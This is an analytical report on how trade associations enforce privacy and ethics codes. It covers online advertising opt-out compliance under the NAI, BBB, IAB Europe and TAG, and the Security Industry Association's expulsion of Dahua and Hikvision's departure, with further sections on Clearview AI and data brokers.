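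This case is the best available test of the deterrent argument, and it gives that argument little support. Despite the threat of expulsion, Epic didn't tell staff what it was doing. A researcher with no power over Epic uncovered the practice, which the annual reviews had missed. To its credit, the NAI responded by looking for better tools. By 2015 its staff were examining 23,293 pieces of data from members' tracking, nearly 50 times as many as the year before, to look for tracking methods other than cookies.

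### What outside researchers found when they tested opt-outs

Mayer's group at Stanford had also tested how NAI members treated people who opted out. Its results, published on July 12, 2011, covered 75 members, 64 of which had tracking content the researchers could examine, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *Stanford University Study Finds Online Tracking May Continue Even After Opt Out*. In Asia IP's *Some Web Advertisers Continue to Track Users Who Opt Out*, Mayer said that 32 of those 64 companies (50 per cent) left tracking cookies in place after the opt-out. MediaPost's *Ad Networks Continue Tracking Users Who Opt Out* gave a count of 33 out of 75 (44 per cent), which included companies that installed new tracking cookies.

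In the announcement of its 2011 report, which covered the same year, the NAI said that "on the whole, evaluated member companies fully met their compliance obligations". Both results could be right. The code required members to stop targeting adverts at people who had opted out, but not to stop collecting data, as Inside Privacy's *Preliminary Results Reported from Stanford Tracking the Trackers Study* pointed out. In *Tracking the Trackers*, the Stanford researchers Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer (2011) made the same criticism of the wider advertising industry's programme, objecting that it let people opt out of seeing adverts based on tracking but not out of the tracking itself.

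The 50 per cent figure therefore shows how little the opt-out gave people who thought it would stop companies from following them, not the rate of code violations. At least eight companies, one in eight of those with tracking content, had promised to stop tracking after an opt-out but left their tracking cookies in place. This reflects worse on members' honesty than the 50 per cent figure does, and the campaign group Consumer Watchdog asked the FTC to investigate the eight companies for deception. At least ten other members removed their cookies without having promised to.

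These preliminary results came from experimental software and cover a single month. They can't establish how often members broke the code in 2014 or 2018, when the NAI had its own scanners. They do include a sample size and a failure rate, which the NAI's statement about 2011 did not.

The privacy consultant Robert Gellman objected to this lack of detail. In *Lacking in Facts, Independence, and Credibility*, Gellman (2012) accused the NAI of publishing "carefully selected and edited information" about its members and its audit process. He also questioned how much it had revealed about the independence of its auditors, and thought its wording hid the degree of compliance. The NAI's phrase "on the whole" supports his last point, because it doesn't show how many members fell short or by how much. A week later, the NAI (2012) replied on its blog that it welcomed ideas for improving the programme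 and took pride in its work.

### Five principles replace the code

On July 1, 2023, the NAI paused enforcement of its 2020 code while it wrote new rules. It called the pause temporary on its *Compliance* page, but the code never came back into force. In December 2024, the NAI replaced it with five high-level principles on transparency, consumer choice, data governance, sensitive personal data and accountability, set out in the *Network Advertising Initiative Principles & Self-Regulatory Framework* (2024).

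The NAI explained that it had written a detailed code because there were no general privacy laws to define members' duties. As more US states passed such laws, a second set of detailed rules could duplicate or conflict with them. The new framework therefore leaves most terms undefined and relies on the meanings in state law. The principles are binding, but the accompanying guidance and best practices are not.

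Members still complete an annual questionnaire and attend an interview, but what staff look for has changed. The 2018 code required an opt-out on both the member's website and the NAI's, and members' opt-out cookies had to last at least five years. Under the new framework, staff review whether a company has a process for offering or honouring choices, along with its descriptions and links. The framework has no equivalent technical requirement, so staff would have had more difficulty treating the faulty opt-out of 2018 as a breach under it.

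The old procedure for suspension and revocation probably no longer applies. It covered material violations of the 2020 code, which no longer exists, and the new framework doesn't mention suspension, revocation, public naming or referral to the FTC. Adherence to the principles remains a condition of membership, so the NAI might still be able to remove a company under its bylaws or membership contract. But members can't tell from the framework which breaches could lead to removal or who would decide.

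The NAI's reason for the change is good where a state has a strong privacy law, since a public authority can enforce duties that the association rarely punished anyone for breaking. The reason is weaker elsewhere, because the principle on consumer choice applies only to activities "which require choice under applicable laws" and so adds no opt-out requirement where the law has none. The critics' older complaint also applies to the new system. Gellman had objected that outsiders couldn't judge compliance from the NAI's reports, and it is even harder to judge whether a company has met a principle that sets no measurable standard.

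## Outside monitors and published decisions in online advertising

The NAI's staff knew which members had broken its code, but the association rarely named them. US online advertising also has a system in which a separate organisation investigates companies and publishes decisions that name them. The rules come from the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), founded by advertising trade associations and best known for AdChoices, the blue triangle on online adverts. The Digital Advertising Accountability Program, run by BBB National Programs, checks whether companies follow the rules. BBB National Programs took over this work from the Council of Better Business Bureaus, the outside monitor in the IAB's code.

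### How the Accountability Program works

The Digital Advertising Accountability Program enforces standards that the advertising industry developed, according to BBB National Programs' *Digital Advertising Accountability Program (DAAP)*. That description doesn't mention who pays for the monitoring, which matters because a monitor that depends on the companies it judges has a reason to be lenient. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) has also used "independent" loosely. According to its *DAA Principles Accountability Update* (2018), it had two "independent Accountability Partners" in 2018, one of which, the Data & Marketing Association, had just become a division of another association that helped found the DAA.

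According to JD Supra's *Ad Industry Enforcer Issues Reminder*, the programme applies the DAA's principles to every company whose conduct they cover, whether or not it belongs to the DAA. This avoids the usual problem that a code applies only to those who join. But a company that never agreed to the principles has no contractual duty to follow them, so the programme has to persuade it.

The programme's staff find cases by monitoring websites and apps, handling thousands of complaints a year from consumers and businesses, and rechecking companies they have already dealt with. They reopened an inquiry into Etsy, an online marketplace, years after an earlier case, to bring the company "back into compliance", according to BBB National Programs' *Digital Advertising & Consumer Privacy*. A company that has corrected a problem can evidently fall out of compliance again as it changes its products.

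If staff find a problem, they open a formal inquiry, recommend changes and publish the result. They can refer a company that won't comply to a federal or state agency. The programme doesn't claim any power to fine.

The programme doesn't always name companies in what it publishes, though. In 2014 it issued a warning about native advertising (ads that imitate the content around them) but declined to identify the recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *BBB Accountability Program Warns Native Advertisers* (2014).

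### The Sonobi decision

Sonobi, an advertising technology company, collects data about people's browsing on other firms' websites. A consumer complained that opting out of its targeted advertising didn't work, even with the industry's own tools. BBB National Programs' *Privacy Watchdog Brings Sonobi into Compliance with Digital Advertising Privacy Best Practices* (2023) describes what followed.

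The programme's staff tested Sonobi's technology repeatedly on several devices and found that after a user opted out through the DAA's or the NAI's tool, Sonobi's servers overwrote the opt-out cookie and the tracking continued. A change to Sonobi's software had stopped the servers from reading these cookies, so they replaced each one with a new personal identifier. Sonobi further undermined the opt-out by passing the contents of its profile cookies to other advertising companies through cookie syncing, in which companies match the identifiers they have each given to the same browser.

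When the programme contacted Sonobi, the company reviewed its systems, found the error and corrected it. The programme confirmed that opt-outs now lasted as users kept browsing. Sonobi also added to its privacy policy a statement that it follows the DAA's principles, which is a public promise the FTC can hold it to.

Sonobi received no penalty beyond publication, much like the unnamed NAI member whose backup opt-out was inaccessible to consumers in 2018. But because Sonobi was named, its customers can read what went wrong and ask the company about it.

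The publicity probably did little damage to Sonobi's business, because the announcement praised the company's "expeditious action" and omitted how long the fault had lasted and how many people it had affected. The case also depended on a consumer noticing that an invisible setting had failed, which most people would never do.

### More than 120 public actions and a referral

The programme published its first six decisions in November 2011, and all six companies changed their practices, according to BBB National Programs' *Accountability Program Achieves Voluntary Compliance With Online Behavioral Advertising Self-Regulation* (2011). The programme reached 100 public actions in April 2019 and had passed 120 by late 2024. The average therefore fell from about 13 actions a year to perhaps four or five.

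BBB National Programs' *First 100 Actions* (2019) reports that the "vast majority" of companies in the programme's first 100 actions cooperated and made the recommended changes. It doesn't give an exact share or the number that refused. It also claims "nearly total compliance" with AdChoices, but its figures cover only companies that the programme had challenged.

Many of the faults were also easy to fix. More than half of the cases involved "enhanced notice", a link that lets visitors learn about the tracking on a page without searching the privacy policy. In routine monitoring, staff found advertising companies collecting data from visitors to MyHeritage, a genealogy and genetic testing company, without such a link. MyHeritage quickly added one. A company has little reason to fight over a link, so a high rate of cooperation in such cases is weak evidence of what companies would do if compliance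 threatened their revenue.

HyperBeard, a mobile game developer, didn't cooperate. Staff from the programme and from a sister unit on children's advertising found that other companies appeared to be collecting data through its cartoon cat game, KleptoCats. They tried repeatedly to contact HyperBeard, without success. In March 2019 they referred it to the FTC, as the Council of Better Business Bureaus' *Self-Regulatory Watchdogs Refer App Developer HyperBeard to Federal Trade Commission* (2019) announced.

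The US government later sued HyperBeard for letting advertising networks track children without their parents' consent. The settlement set a penalty of $4 million but suspended it once HyperBeard paid $150,000, because the company couldn't afford the full amount. HyperBeard also had to destroy the data. The FTC publicly thanked both units for the referral.

This is a good result for a monitor that HyperBeard had ignored. But the case rested on a children's privacy law that bound HyperBeard regardless of the DAA's principles. If HyperBeard had only left out an enhanced notice link and had never claimed to follow the principles, the FTC would have had much weaker grounds for a case.

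### Suspension from Europe's consent system

IAB Europe, a trade association in Brussels, can impose a stronger penalty because it runs a system used in online advertising. Its Transparency and Consent Framework, launched in 2017, standardises how websites ask visitors for permission to use their data and pass on the answers. Companies can use the framework without joining IAB Europe, so suspension from the framework is separate from expulsion from the association.

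IAB Europe's *TCF Compliance Report 2024* explains how the system works. An advertising company that wants to use visitors' data registers as a "vendor" and declares what it does with the data and how long its cookies last. IAB Europe adds it to the Global Vendor List, a public registry that software can read. A website's consent management platform, the software behind its cookie banner, uses the list to show visitors which vendors want their data. The platform records each visitor's choices as a string of ones and zeros, called the TC String, which vendors must read and obey.

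Suspension removes a vendor from this list. Platforms that use the current list then stop offering the vendor to visitors, so it can't obtain consent through the framework. A suspended consent platform is removed from a similar list. It could then lose customers, because Google requires publishers that use its advertising products to have a certified platform integrated with the framework before they show personalised adverts in the UK or the European Economic Area. Much of the effect of IAB Europe's suspensions comes from this requirement.

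IAB Europe has checked consent platforms since 2019 and extended its checks to vendors in August 2021 (IAB Europe, 2021). It tests each registered platform before adding it to the list. Afterwards, staff audit at least three commercial platforms a month and usually test at least 15 vendors' technology on live websites. A program checks the web addresses in every vendor's registration each week. Users and companies can also report suspected breaches.

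A platform found in breach has five business days to respond, and then gets a suspension warning that allows ten more, according to PPC Land's *TCF enforcement more than doubled in 2025, IAB Europe report shows*. If the fault remains, IAB Europe suspends the platform until it fixes the problem. A fourth breach within 12 months leads to immediate suspension for at least two weeks, or one week for a vendor with faulty registration details. IAB Europe permanently excludes a company caught tampering with TC Strings four times in a year.

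| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered vendors | 885 | 953 |
| Enforcement procedures against vendors | 269 | 587 |
| Vendor suspensions | 23 | 41 |
| Registered consent platforms | 177 | 181 |
| Enforcement procedures against platforms | 40 | 51 |
| Platform suspensions | 0 | 1 |

These are far more suspensions than the NAI reported, but the reasons for them were less serious. All 23 vendor suspensions in 2024 involved web addresses that vendors had to supply. Seventeen involved the address of a file listing the vendor's cookies, and six involved the address of a privacy policy. The 41 suspensions in 2025 were for the same two faults or for mismatches between a vendor's registration and its list of cookies.

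IAB Europe also found more serious conduct. In 2024 it opened 17 procedures over how vendors behaved on live websites, including vendors that set cookies before visitors had consented. None led to suspension, probably because the vendors fixed the problem before the deadline, which is all the procedure requires of a first offender. The mix of cases also reflects what IAB Europe can detect easily. Software can check every vendor for broken links each week, while testing a vendor's live technology takes much more work.

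Consent platforms often fail audits. In 2025, 53 per cent of audits found that withdrawing consent was harder than giving it, up from 42 per cent the year before. Only one platform was suspended, and it returned after correcting its faults. IAB Europe has a financial interest in keeping platforms registered. The Belgian data protection regulator estimated that IAB Europe received a little over $1 million a year from their fees, according to AdExchanger's *The TCF, IAB Europe's GDPR Workaround, Got Shot Down By Belgium's DPA*.

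Suspending a vendor relies on other companies' software, because a consent platform with an old copy of the vendor list can keep offering a vendor that IAB Europe has suspended. In 2025, about 14 per cent of platform audits found a list older than the last two versions.

IAB Europe can exclude companies, but it doesn't publicize its decisions as the Accountability Program does. In 2021 it had sent warnings to about ten consent platforms in six months and suspended "one or two", but its agreements with them forbade it to name them, according to Digiday's *IAB Europe suspends consent management firms*. The early suspension of the advertising company Vectaury did become public and prompted a statement from IAB UK. Anyone can compare versions of the vendor list and see that a company has gone, but not whether it was suspended or left by choice.

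### IAB Europe's own liability

IAB Europe polices whether other companies respect privacy law, but in February 2022 the Belgian data protection regulator ruled that IAB Europe and its framework had violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The regulator fined IAB Europe €250,000 and required a plan to fix the problems. IAB Europe argued that it had only set a standard for others to use.

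The central question in the dispute was whether IAB Europe was a "controller", an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and so has legal duties for it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a TC String was personal data and that IAB Europe could be a joint controller, one that shares those decisions with others.

The case then went back to Belgium, where the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, largely upheld the regulator's findings in May 2025 (DLA Piper, *Brussels Court of Appeal rules on IAB Europe and the TC String*, 2025). It also upheld the fine (Lewis Silkin, *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB for GDPR violations*, 2025). The court held IAB Europe jointly responsible for the use of TC Strings within the framework, but rejected the regulator's view that it was also responsible for what companies did with people's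 data in the advertising auctions that followed.

According to the law firm Freshfields, IAB Europe's power to enforce its rules was one of the factors that persuaded the court that it helped to organise how companies used the data. The ruling doesn't appear to have discouraged IAB Europe from enforcing its rules, since it more than doubled its procedures against vendors that year. Other associations might conclude that it is safer to publish a standard and leave others to enforce it.

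The litigation continues, though it has narrowed. In January 2026 the Market Court annulled the regulator's approval of IAB Europe's plan to fix the framework and ordered it to reassess the plan with a narrower scope. According to PPC Land, the fine remained in place in March 2026 and the violations found in 2022 were still unresolved.

### Anti-fraud seals that lapse quietly

The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) can exclude a company in a different way, by withdrawing a certificate that advertisers look for. Three US advertising associations, including IAB, announced its creation in 2014. Its best-known certificate, Certified Against Fraud, covers measures against fake traffic, such as automated programs that load adverts no person will see.

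TAG (2022) let companies earn the seal through their own signed statements or through an outside audit, which was required for some markets, including Europe. A certified company that broke the rules could lose the seal after a chance to rebut the allegation and appeal.

There is no publicly known case of TAG withdrawing its anti-fraud seal from a company for breaking the rules, though it may have done so privately. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal asked TAG how many certifications it had suspended or revoked. They wrote after outside researchers reported that at least nine TAG-certified companies had helped place adverts on a website known to host child sexual abuse material. The senators said certified companies linked to illegal websites had stayed in good standing.

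The closest public case concerns another seal, for brand safety, meant to reassure advertisers that their adverts won't appear beside harmful content. In September 2023 the campaign group Check My Ads complained that X, formerly Twitter, didn't meet the seal's requirements. TAG's chief executive, Mike Zaneis, confirmed to Digiday that it was investigating. By March 2024 X was no longer on the list of certified companies.

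Check My Ads' *Elon Musk's X lost a HUGE brand safety certification after our complaint* reported that TAG confirmed X no longer held the brand safety seal but remained a member. Check My Ads learned of the change by watching TAG's online registry, because TAG doesn't announce the outcomes of its investigations. MediaPost's *TAG Restores X's Brand Safety Seal* reported that TAG had removed X and later certified it again. Check My Ads attributed the loss to its complaint, and the timing supports that. But TAG's anti-fraud seal must be renewed early each year, and if the brand safety seal follows the same calendar, X could have missed or failed a renewal without any finding against it.

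Withdrawing a seal is also a weak penalty for a large company that can give it up without losing customers. Google and The Trade Desk, which runs a major system for buying adverts, let their TAG certifications lapse and didn't intend to renew them, according to PPC Land's *Trustworthy Accountability Group*. Zaneis accepted their explanation that another body's audits now covered much of what TAG checks. Procter & Gamble, which had helped to spread the seals by insisting on certification, now only encourages it. The number of seals fell from 326 in 2025 to 307 in 2026.

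### Breaches that outside checks miss

An outside monitor can publish a decision or exclude a company only if it detects the breach. In Europe's consent system, someone at a website or consent platform could falsify the record of a visitor's choice, and AdExchanger reported in covering the 2022 ruling that neither IAB Europe nor advertisers could identify this afterwards. The rules reserve permanent suspension for repeated tampering, which may be the hardest breach to prove.

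Checks can also measure the wrong thing. In July 2026 TAG and two partners analysed websites full of low-quality AI-generated material. PPC Land reported that the advertising space on these sites received a premium grade more than 70 per cent of the time and had a lower rate of invalid traffic than ordinary sites. Real people were apparently seeing the adverts, so a test for fake traffic would not identify these sites as a problem.

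A monitor that works case by case may be unable to handle every breach, even when breaches are easy to detect. The privacy firm webXray tested advertising services in California and found 194 that ignored people's opt-out settings, according to EMARKETER's *Big Tech platforms continue tracking users who opt out, audit finds*. In 86 per cent of page loads, Google's systems behaved as if the user had not opted out. Some of those settings were browser signals rather than the DAA's own tools, so the audit doesn't count breaches of the DAA's principles. But at four or five public actions a year, the Accountability Program would need about four decades to act against that many services.

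## Expulsion in biometrics and video surveillance

The clearest public case of an association expelling a technology company under its code is the Security Industry Association's (SIA) expulsion of Dahua Technology in June 2021. Dahua and Hikvision are the world's two largest makers of surveillance cameras. Hikvision resigned from the SIA the next month, while a complaint against it was pending. Both companies are Chinese, and both had worked for the police in Xinjiang, where China is accused of detaining up to a million people, mostly Uyghurs.

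### From blacklist to expulsion

The US government acted against Dahua and Hikvision long before SIA did. In 2018 Congress banned federal agencies from buying new equipment from either company, citing national security, as The Record's *Dahua, Hikvision out of security camera industry group* reports. That same year, SIA presented Dahua as a "cyber responsible partner" and featured a Dahua salesperson at a cybersecurity forum, according to IPVM's *Dahua's Terrible Cybersecurity, Buys Credibility From PSA And SIA*.

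IPVM, a trade publication and SIA member, tests surveillance equipment and investigates the companies that make it. Its *SIA Plays Dumb On OEMs And Hikua Ban* accused SIA of trying to undermine the federal ban to protect members that sold other companies' cameras under their own names. If that was right, SIA had a commercial reason to go easy on Dahua and Hikvision.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including Dahua and Hikvision, on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, over their alleged role in human rights abuses. A month later IPVM found that Hikvision had advertised a camera that could identify Uyghurs by their appearance. When IPVM asked SIA about Hikvision's membership, SIA replied that it would probably issue a statement if its board ever decided to review a member.

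SIA moved much faster against Aventura, an American member. In November 2019, federal prosecutors charged the company with selling Chinese-made equipment as American (Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, *Aventura Technologies, Inc. and its Senior Management Charged with Fraud, Money Laundering*, 2019). Within about a week, SIA said it was reviewing Aventura's membership and deleted the company's profile from its website.

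SIA had no ethics code at that point. It introduced one with nine principles in July 2020. The Security Industry Association's *SIA Adopts New Ethics Principles* (2020) lists penalties for a "material violation" ranging from a warning to expulsion. Ron Hawkins of SIA told SecurityInformed that the association's leaders would interpret the word "knowingly" in the human rights principle. He wouldn't say whether the code covered what a global company did outside its US subsidiary. This was crucial for Dahua, whose alleged abuses took place in China.

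The surveillance research firm IPVM filed a complaint against Dahua in November 2020, after finding that the company had advertised Uyghur detection to Chinese police. Dahua denied selling such a function. IPVM and the Los Angeles Times then found Dahua documents that referred to "real-time Uyghur warnings", according to Biometric Update's *Investigation reveals Dahua biometric systems sent ethnicity warnings to Chinese police*. In March 2021 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, named Dahua as a threat to national security. The board of the Security Industry Association (SIA) expelled Dahua three months later.

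The Security Industry Association (SIA) told the public very little about why it expelled Dahua. *SIA Supports Ethical Uses of Security Technology* announced that the board had acted in accordance with the code, but it didn't identify a principle, describe any conduct or cite any evidence. An expelled company could apply for reinstatement after a year, but SIA set no public conditions for readmission, so Dahua couldn't tell from the announcement what it would have to change. Dahua was still not a member in early 2023.

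### Dahua's objections

SIA had left out its reason for the decision, but Dahua said SIA had told it that the decision was based on the Entity List, according to Security Sales & Integration's *SIA Terminates Dahua's Membership for Violating Code of Ethics*. Dahua then challenged that reasoning on several grounds.

One complaint was that SIA had accepted Dahua's dues for 2019, 2020 and 2021 without warning that the listing put the company's membership at risk. This is only partly persuasive, because SIA had no code when the government listed Dahua, and Hawkins had said in 2020 that SIA would deal with problems involving existing members when they renewed. But SIA evidently renewed Dahua's membership under the code, when the listing was already public.

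Dahua also argued that the Entity List was neither a ban on its US business nor a factual assessment of its operations, and that companies got no due process before the government listed them. This is its best point, because SIA's human rights principle covers products that an authority has "finally determined" to support abuses, whereas the Entity List names organisations. SIA could have avoided the difficulty by relying on another principle, which requires members to oppose uses of their products that "assist or abet prejudice" and doesn't depend on a government finding. SIA never said which principle Dahua had broken, so outsiders can't tell whether the board considered doing this.

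Finally, Dahua said that SIA had gathered no evidence beyond one outlet's reporting, and that the outlet's core allegations were false. SIA's chief executive, Don Erickson, later said in Biometric Update's *No ISC West for Hikvision, Dahua in wake of ethics violations* that the association relies on thorough research, considers the accused member's side and assesses "intent, knowledge and substantiality", but he was describing the process in general. The public evidence against Dahua was strong, so the expulsion may well have been right, but SIA has published no findings on Dahua that would show whether the board followed that process.

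### Hikvision leaves before a ruling

IPVM filed a similar complaint against Hikvision on March 15, 2021. Hikvision resigned in July after about ten years as a member, and blamed IPVM. In its letter, described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Hikvision resigns its SIA membership*, Hikvision called IPVM's staff "bullies" and alleged that IPVM had used its membership to obtain seats on SIA's board. Erickson corrected this, saying that IPVM served on SIA's government relations committee but had no leadership role there and no board seat.

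IPVM's founder, John Honovich, said Hikvision had left SIA to avoid expulsion. He didn't think SIA had held a final vote, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Hikvision Submits Membership Resignation Letter to SIA* (2021). SIA said its policies didn't allow it to comment on one member's complaint against another, so it would not confirm that there was a case.

Both accounts are self-serving, but the timing supports Honovich's. Hikvision had apparently been complaining about IPVM on its own website since 2017, but it had stayed in SIA. Hikvision left four months after IPVM's complaint and one month after the board expelled Dahua for much the same alleged conduct.

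By resigning, Hikvision avoided both a public finding against it and the one-year wait for reinstatement, which SIA had announced only for expelled companies. In its letter, Hikvision said it looked forward to "potentially working with SIA in the future". SIA could have finished the case and published a ruling on its former member, but Erickson said only that the association respected any member's decision to leave.

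### Exclusion from trade shows

SIA also sponsors ISC West, an annual security trade show in Las Vegas. The trade press article *Hikvision & Dahua Barred From Exhibiting at ISC West* (Bosch, 2023) reports that the show's owner, RX, confirmed in February 2023 that Dahua and Hikvision would not be exhibiting, but wouldn't explain the decision. SIA said that exhibitors at its events were members that had agreed to follow the code, and that these two companies were neither members nor exhibitors.

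The ban probably did Hikvision and Dahua little harm that year. Neither company had exhibited at the show since 2019, and Dahua said it hadn't planned to return. Their sales staff could still attend, and IPVM expected Hikvision's cameras to appear on its partners' stands. The publisher of the trade magazine Security Today predicted in *ISC West Is Two Months Away* that staying away would not break either business.

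SIA's explanation also doesn't fit another exhibitor, Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios. Hytera was subject to the same federal purchasing ban, and US prosecutors had indicted it for conspiring to steal trade secrets from Motorola. It wasn't an SIA member, yet it had a small stand at the 2023 show and booked a much larger one for 2024, according to IPVM's *Criminally Indicted / NDAA Banned Hytera Should Not Exhibit At ISC West*. SIA and RX declined to comment. Hytera didn't exhibit in 2024, but IPVM attributed this mainly to a temporary worldwide ban on its sales.

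ASIS International, the other large American security association, let Hikvision exhibit at its show in Atlanta in September 2022, 14 months after the company left SIA. Hikvision rented a 40-by-30-foot stand for more than $60,000, according to IPVM's *Hikvision USA Exhibiting At GSX 2022, ASIS Silent*. IPVM asked ASIS about it five times and got no answer.

ASIS couldn't have expelled Hikvision as SIA expelled Dahua, because its members are individual professionals (about 34,000 in 2020), but it could have turned down the booking. The following year ASIS gave up its enforceable code of ethics. A task force had reviewed five years of complaints and found that most concerned defamation or business disputes, often between consultants. According to ASIS International's *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct*, the task force also thought that ethical norms varied too much between countries, and that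 investigations were slow and expensive when the association couldn't compel anyone to cooperate. ASIS can still remove members under a separate code on behaviour at its events and use of its brand.

SIA has the same difficulty investigating a member that won't cooperate, and investigating one that operates in Xinjiang is even harder. It therefore has good reason to wait for a government to establish the facts, as it did in its next public cases.

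### Evolv, Verkada and the 2025 revision

SIA revised its code on April 24, 2025, keeping the nine original principles word for word and adding the one on obeying the law. It had already changed who decides cases. In 2020 it had said its executive committee would make the final decisions, but by the time it expelled Dahua, the committee made recommendations and the full board decided.

The Security Industry Association (SIA) announced the outcome of two complaints at about the same time, in *SIA Reaffirms Commitment to Supporting Responsible and Ethical Uses of Security Technology* (2025). The first concerned Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners and had settled a case with the FTC over its marketing. SIA's board sent Evolv a letter of caution that stressed the importance of ethical business practices. The FTC settlement was costlier because it gave some school customers a right to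 cancel their contracts. The company estimated that this put about $3.9 million of its annual recurring revenue at risk, or roughly 4 per cent, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*.

The other complaint concerned Verkada, a camera company. The FTC had alleged that Verkada's poor security let a hacker access customers' cameras, and Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million over its marketing emails. SIA dismissed the complaint because the conduct had occurred before Verkada joined. A company can therefore join SIA after settling a serious case with a regulator and face no discipline for what it did.

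This is hard to compare with the treatment of Dahua, which was listed after it joined SIA but before the code existed. SIA may think members are responsible for anything they do while they belong, even before they affirm the code. Or it may have punished Dahua for conduct that continued after July 2020. Either position would be defensible, but SIA hasn't publicly adopted one.

Naming Evolv was still a step towards openness. Hawkins had said in 2020 that SIA was unlikely to announce any enforcement short of expulsion.

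### Code, blacklist or complainant?

Dahua's expulsion has three plausible explanations: SIA's new code worked as intended, the government's blacklisting forced SIA to act, or IPVM kept pressing SIA until it did. SIA's other public cases help distinguish between them.

| Company | Government action | Complaint by an SIA member | Result at SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aventura | Criminal charges, November 2019 | None known | Membership review, before the code existed |
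| Dahua | Entity List, October 2019 | IPVM, November 2020 | Expulsion, June 2021 |
| Hikvision | Entity List, October 2019 | IPVM, March 2021 | Resignation, July 2021 |
| Evolv | FTC settlement | Unnamed member | Letter of caution, announced April 2025 |
| Verkada | FTC settlement | Unnamed member | Dismissal, announced April 2025 |

If the code was responsible, SIA should have become stricter after July 2020 and sometimes punished members that no government had acted against. SIA did become stricter, and Biometric Update's *Some in biometric surveillance industry think Uyghur-targeting vendors are getting a pass* called the expulsion unprecedented for the association. But every known case followed government action, even when SIA could have relied on a principle that didn't require such action. SIA had also said in 2019, before the code existed, that it was reviewing Aventura's membership,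 so it didn't need a code to open a case against Dahua.

The October 2019 blacklisting of Dahua and Hikvision was not enough by itself to get them expelled. SIA's board waited 20 months to expel Dahua, and Hikvision was still a member at the time. ASIS rented Hikvision a stand despite the listing. But the blacklisting clearly mattered. Dahua said SIA cited it as the basis for the decision, and Erickson has said that government action can lead SIA to open a case itself. A government finding also makes an expulsion look less like a boycott by competitors, which matters under competition law.

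SIA acted after IPVM complained, as would be expected if IPVM was responsible. It first expelled Dahua, the company IPVM had complained about first. SIA had taken no action against either company for more than a year after the blacklisting, although IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* had been public since 2018. The later cases also began with complaints from members. IPVM had campaigned against Evolv too, but SIA didn't say who complained in 2025.

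IPVM's complaint best explains why SIA acted when it did, and the blacklisting best explains why the complaint succeeded. The code mattered mainly because it gave IPVM a formal way to complain and made it awkward for SIA to do nothing. IPVM's influence is hard to measure exactly, because its complaint came with new evidence about Dahua's software and the FCC acted while SIA was considering the case. A well-supported complaint about a member that no government had acted against would be a better test, but SIA has never announced the result of such a complaint.

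### Conduct and sales after the expulsion

Dahua said that losing its membership did "not materially impact" its business. It had an incentive to say so, but little evidence contradicts it. Its 2021 annual report, published in April 2022, still listed five subsidiaries in the Uyghur region, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Surveillance Tech Series*. In late 2022, IPVM again questioned Dahua about ethnic targeting in its product documentation. Dahua called this an error and thanked IPVM for pointing it out, according to Biometric Update's *Surprises in China's ongoing biometric surveillance of its Uyghurs*.

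Dahua eventually withdrew from some of this work, disclosing in December 2024 that it and its subsidiaries were ending contracts for five projects with local governments in Xinjiang, all agreed in 2016 and 2017. Some were still operating at the time, according to Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts*. The withdrawal came three and a half years after the expulsion, while Chinese surveillance companies were adjusting to changes in their foreign markets, so SIA deserves very little of the credit.

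Government action had a more visible effect on sales than expulsion did. Biometric Update's *Bosch considers dumping Dahua cameras after biometric ethnicity-warning revelations* reports that Bosch, the German manufacturer, sold cameras made by Dahua but stopped using Dahua for its US products after the 2019 sanctions, well before SIA acted. In November 2022 the FCC voted to restrict sales and imports of new equipment from Dahua and Hikvision. SIA's code doesn't stop members from buying, installing or reselling an expelled company's cameras.

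Hikvision also had less to lose in America than its size suggests. In 2019 IPVM put the US share of its revenue at about 5 per cent, compared with more than 70 per cent from China. An American association has little power over a company whose main customers are elsewhere, particularly when the alleged abuse is part of what those customers pay for.

### Clearview AI and the other biometrics associations

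There is no widely reported case of the Biometrics Institute, the International Biometrics and Identity Association (IBIA) or the British Security Industry Association sanctioning a member, though they may have done so privately. The Biometrics Institute's list of supplier members shrank from 106 in February 2025 to 101 that November, but its registers don't record why companies leave.

Clearview AI looks like an obvious candidate for punishment. The company collected billions of images of people online without asking them, and sells police a system that searches the collection for a face. Regulators have repeatedly found against it. By July 2022 it had received several fines, according to Biometric Update's *Biometrics providers face up to misconceptions, reputational harms and transparency barriers*, and in 2023 Australian authorities found that the country's privacy law applied to it.

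Clearview is not among the 205 organisations in the Biometrics Institute's *Member Register November 2025* (2025) or the 26 companies in the International Biometrics + Identity Association's *Our Members*. It could have been a member of either earlier, or it may never have joined any association. No association is publicly known to have expelled it. The Biometrics Institute's members include the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK privacy regulator that has been fighting Clearview.

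It is also unclear whether Clearview ever belonged to SIA, which had no ethics code when the company became notorious in early 2020. That February, after New Jersey's attorney general asked police to stop using Clearview, an SIA lobbyist urged the state's legislators to study facial recognition further before restricting it, and said police should use it lawfully and ethically. Biometric Update's *SIA testifies to lawmakers as fallout for police from Clearview AI* doesn't mention any disciplinary action by SIA.

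Clearview's customers put more pressure on it than any association did. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, had a one-year, $25,000 contract with Clearview. They stopped working with the company after they tried to find out how it had used its technology in the past and couldn't satisfy their own audit requirements. Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using the technology. In 2022 Clearview settled an American Civil Liberties Union lawsuit, brought under an Illinois biometric privacy law, by agreeing to restrict sales of its database.

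None of this shut the company down. In 2025 Clearview passed a data security audit, which checks how well a company protects data but not whether it should have collected it. By September 2026 its collection had grown to more than 70 billion images, the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using its system, and it was still arguing with the UK regulator, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI Biometrics News*.

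## Data brokers and the sale of location data

Like Clearview AI, data brokers sell information about people who aren't their customers. California law defines a data broker as a business that collects and sells personal information about consumers with whom it has no direct relationship, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). The buyers include advertisers, government contractors and other brokers.

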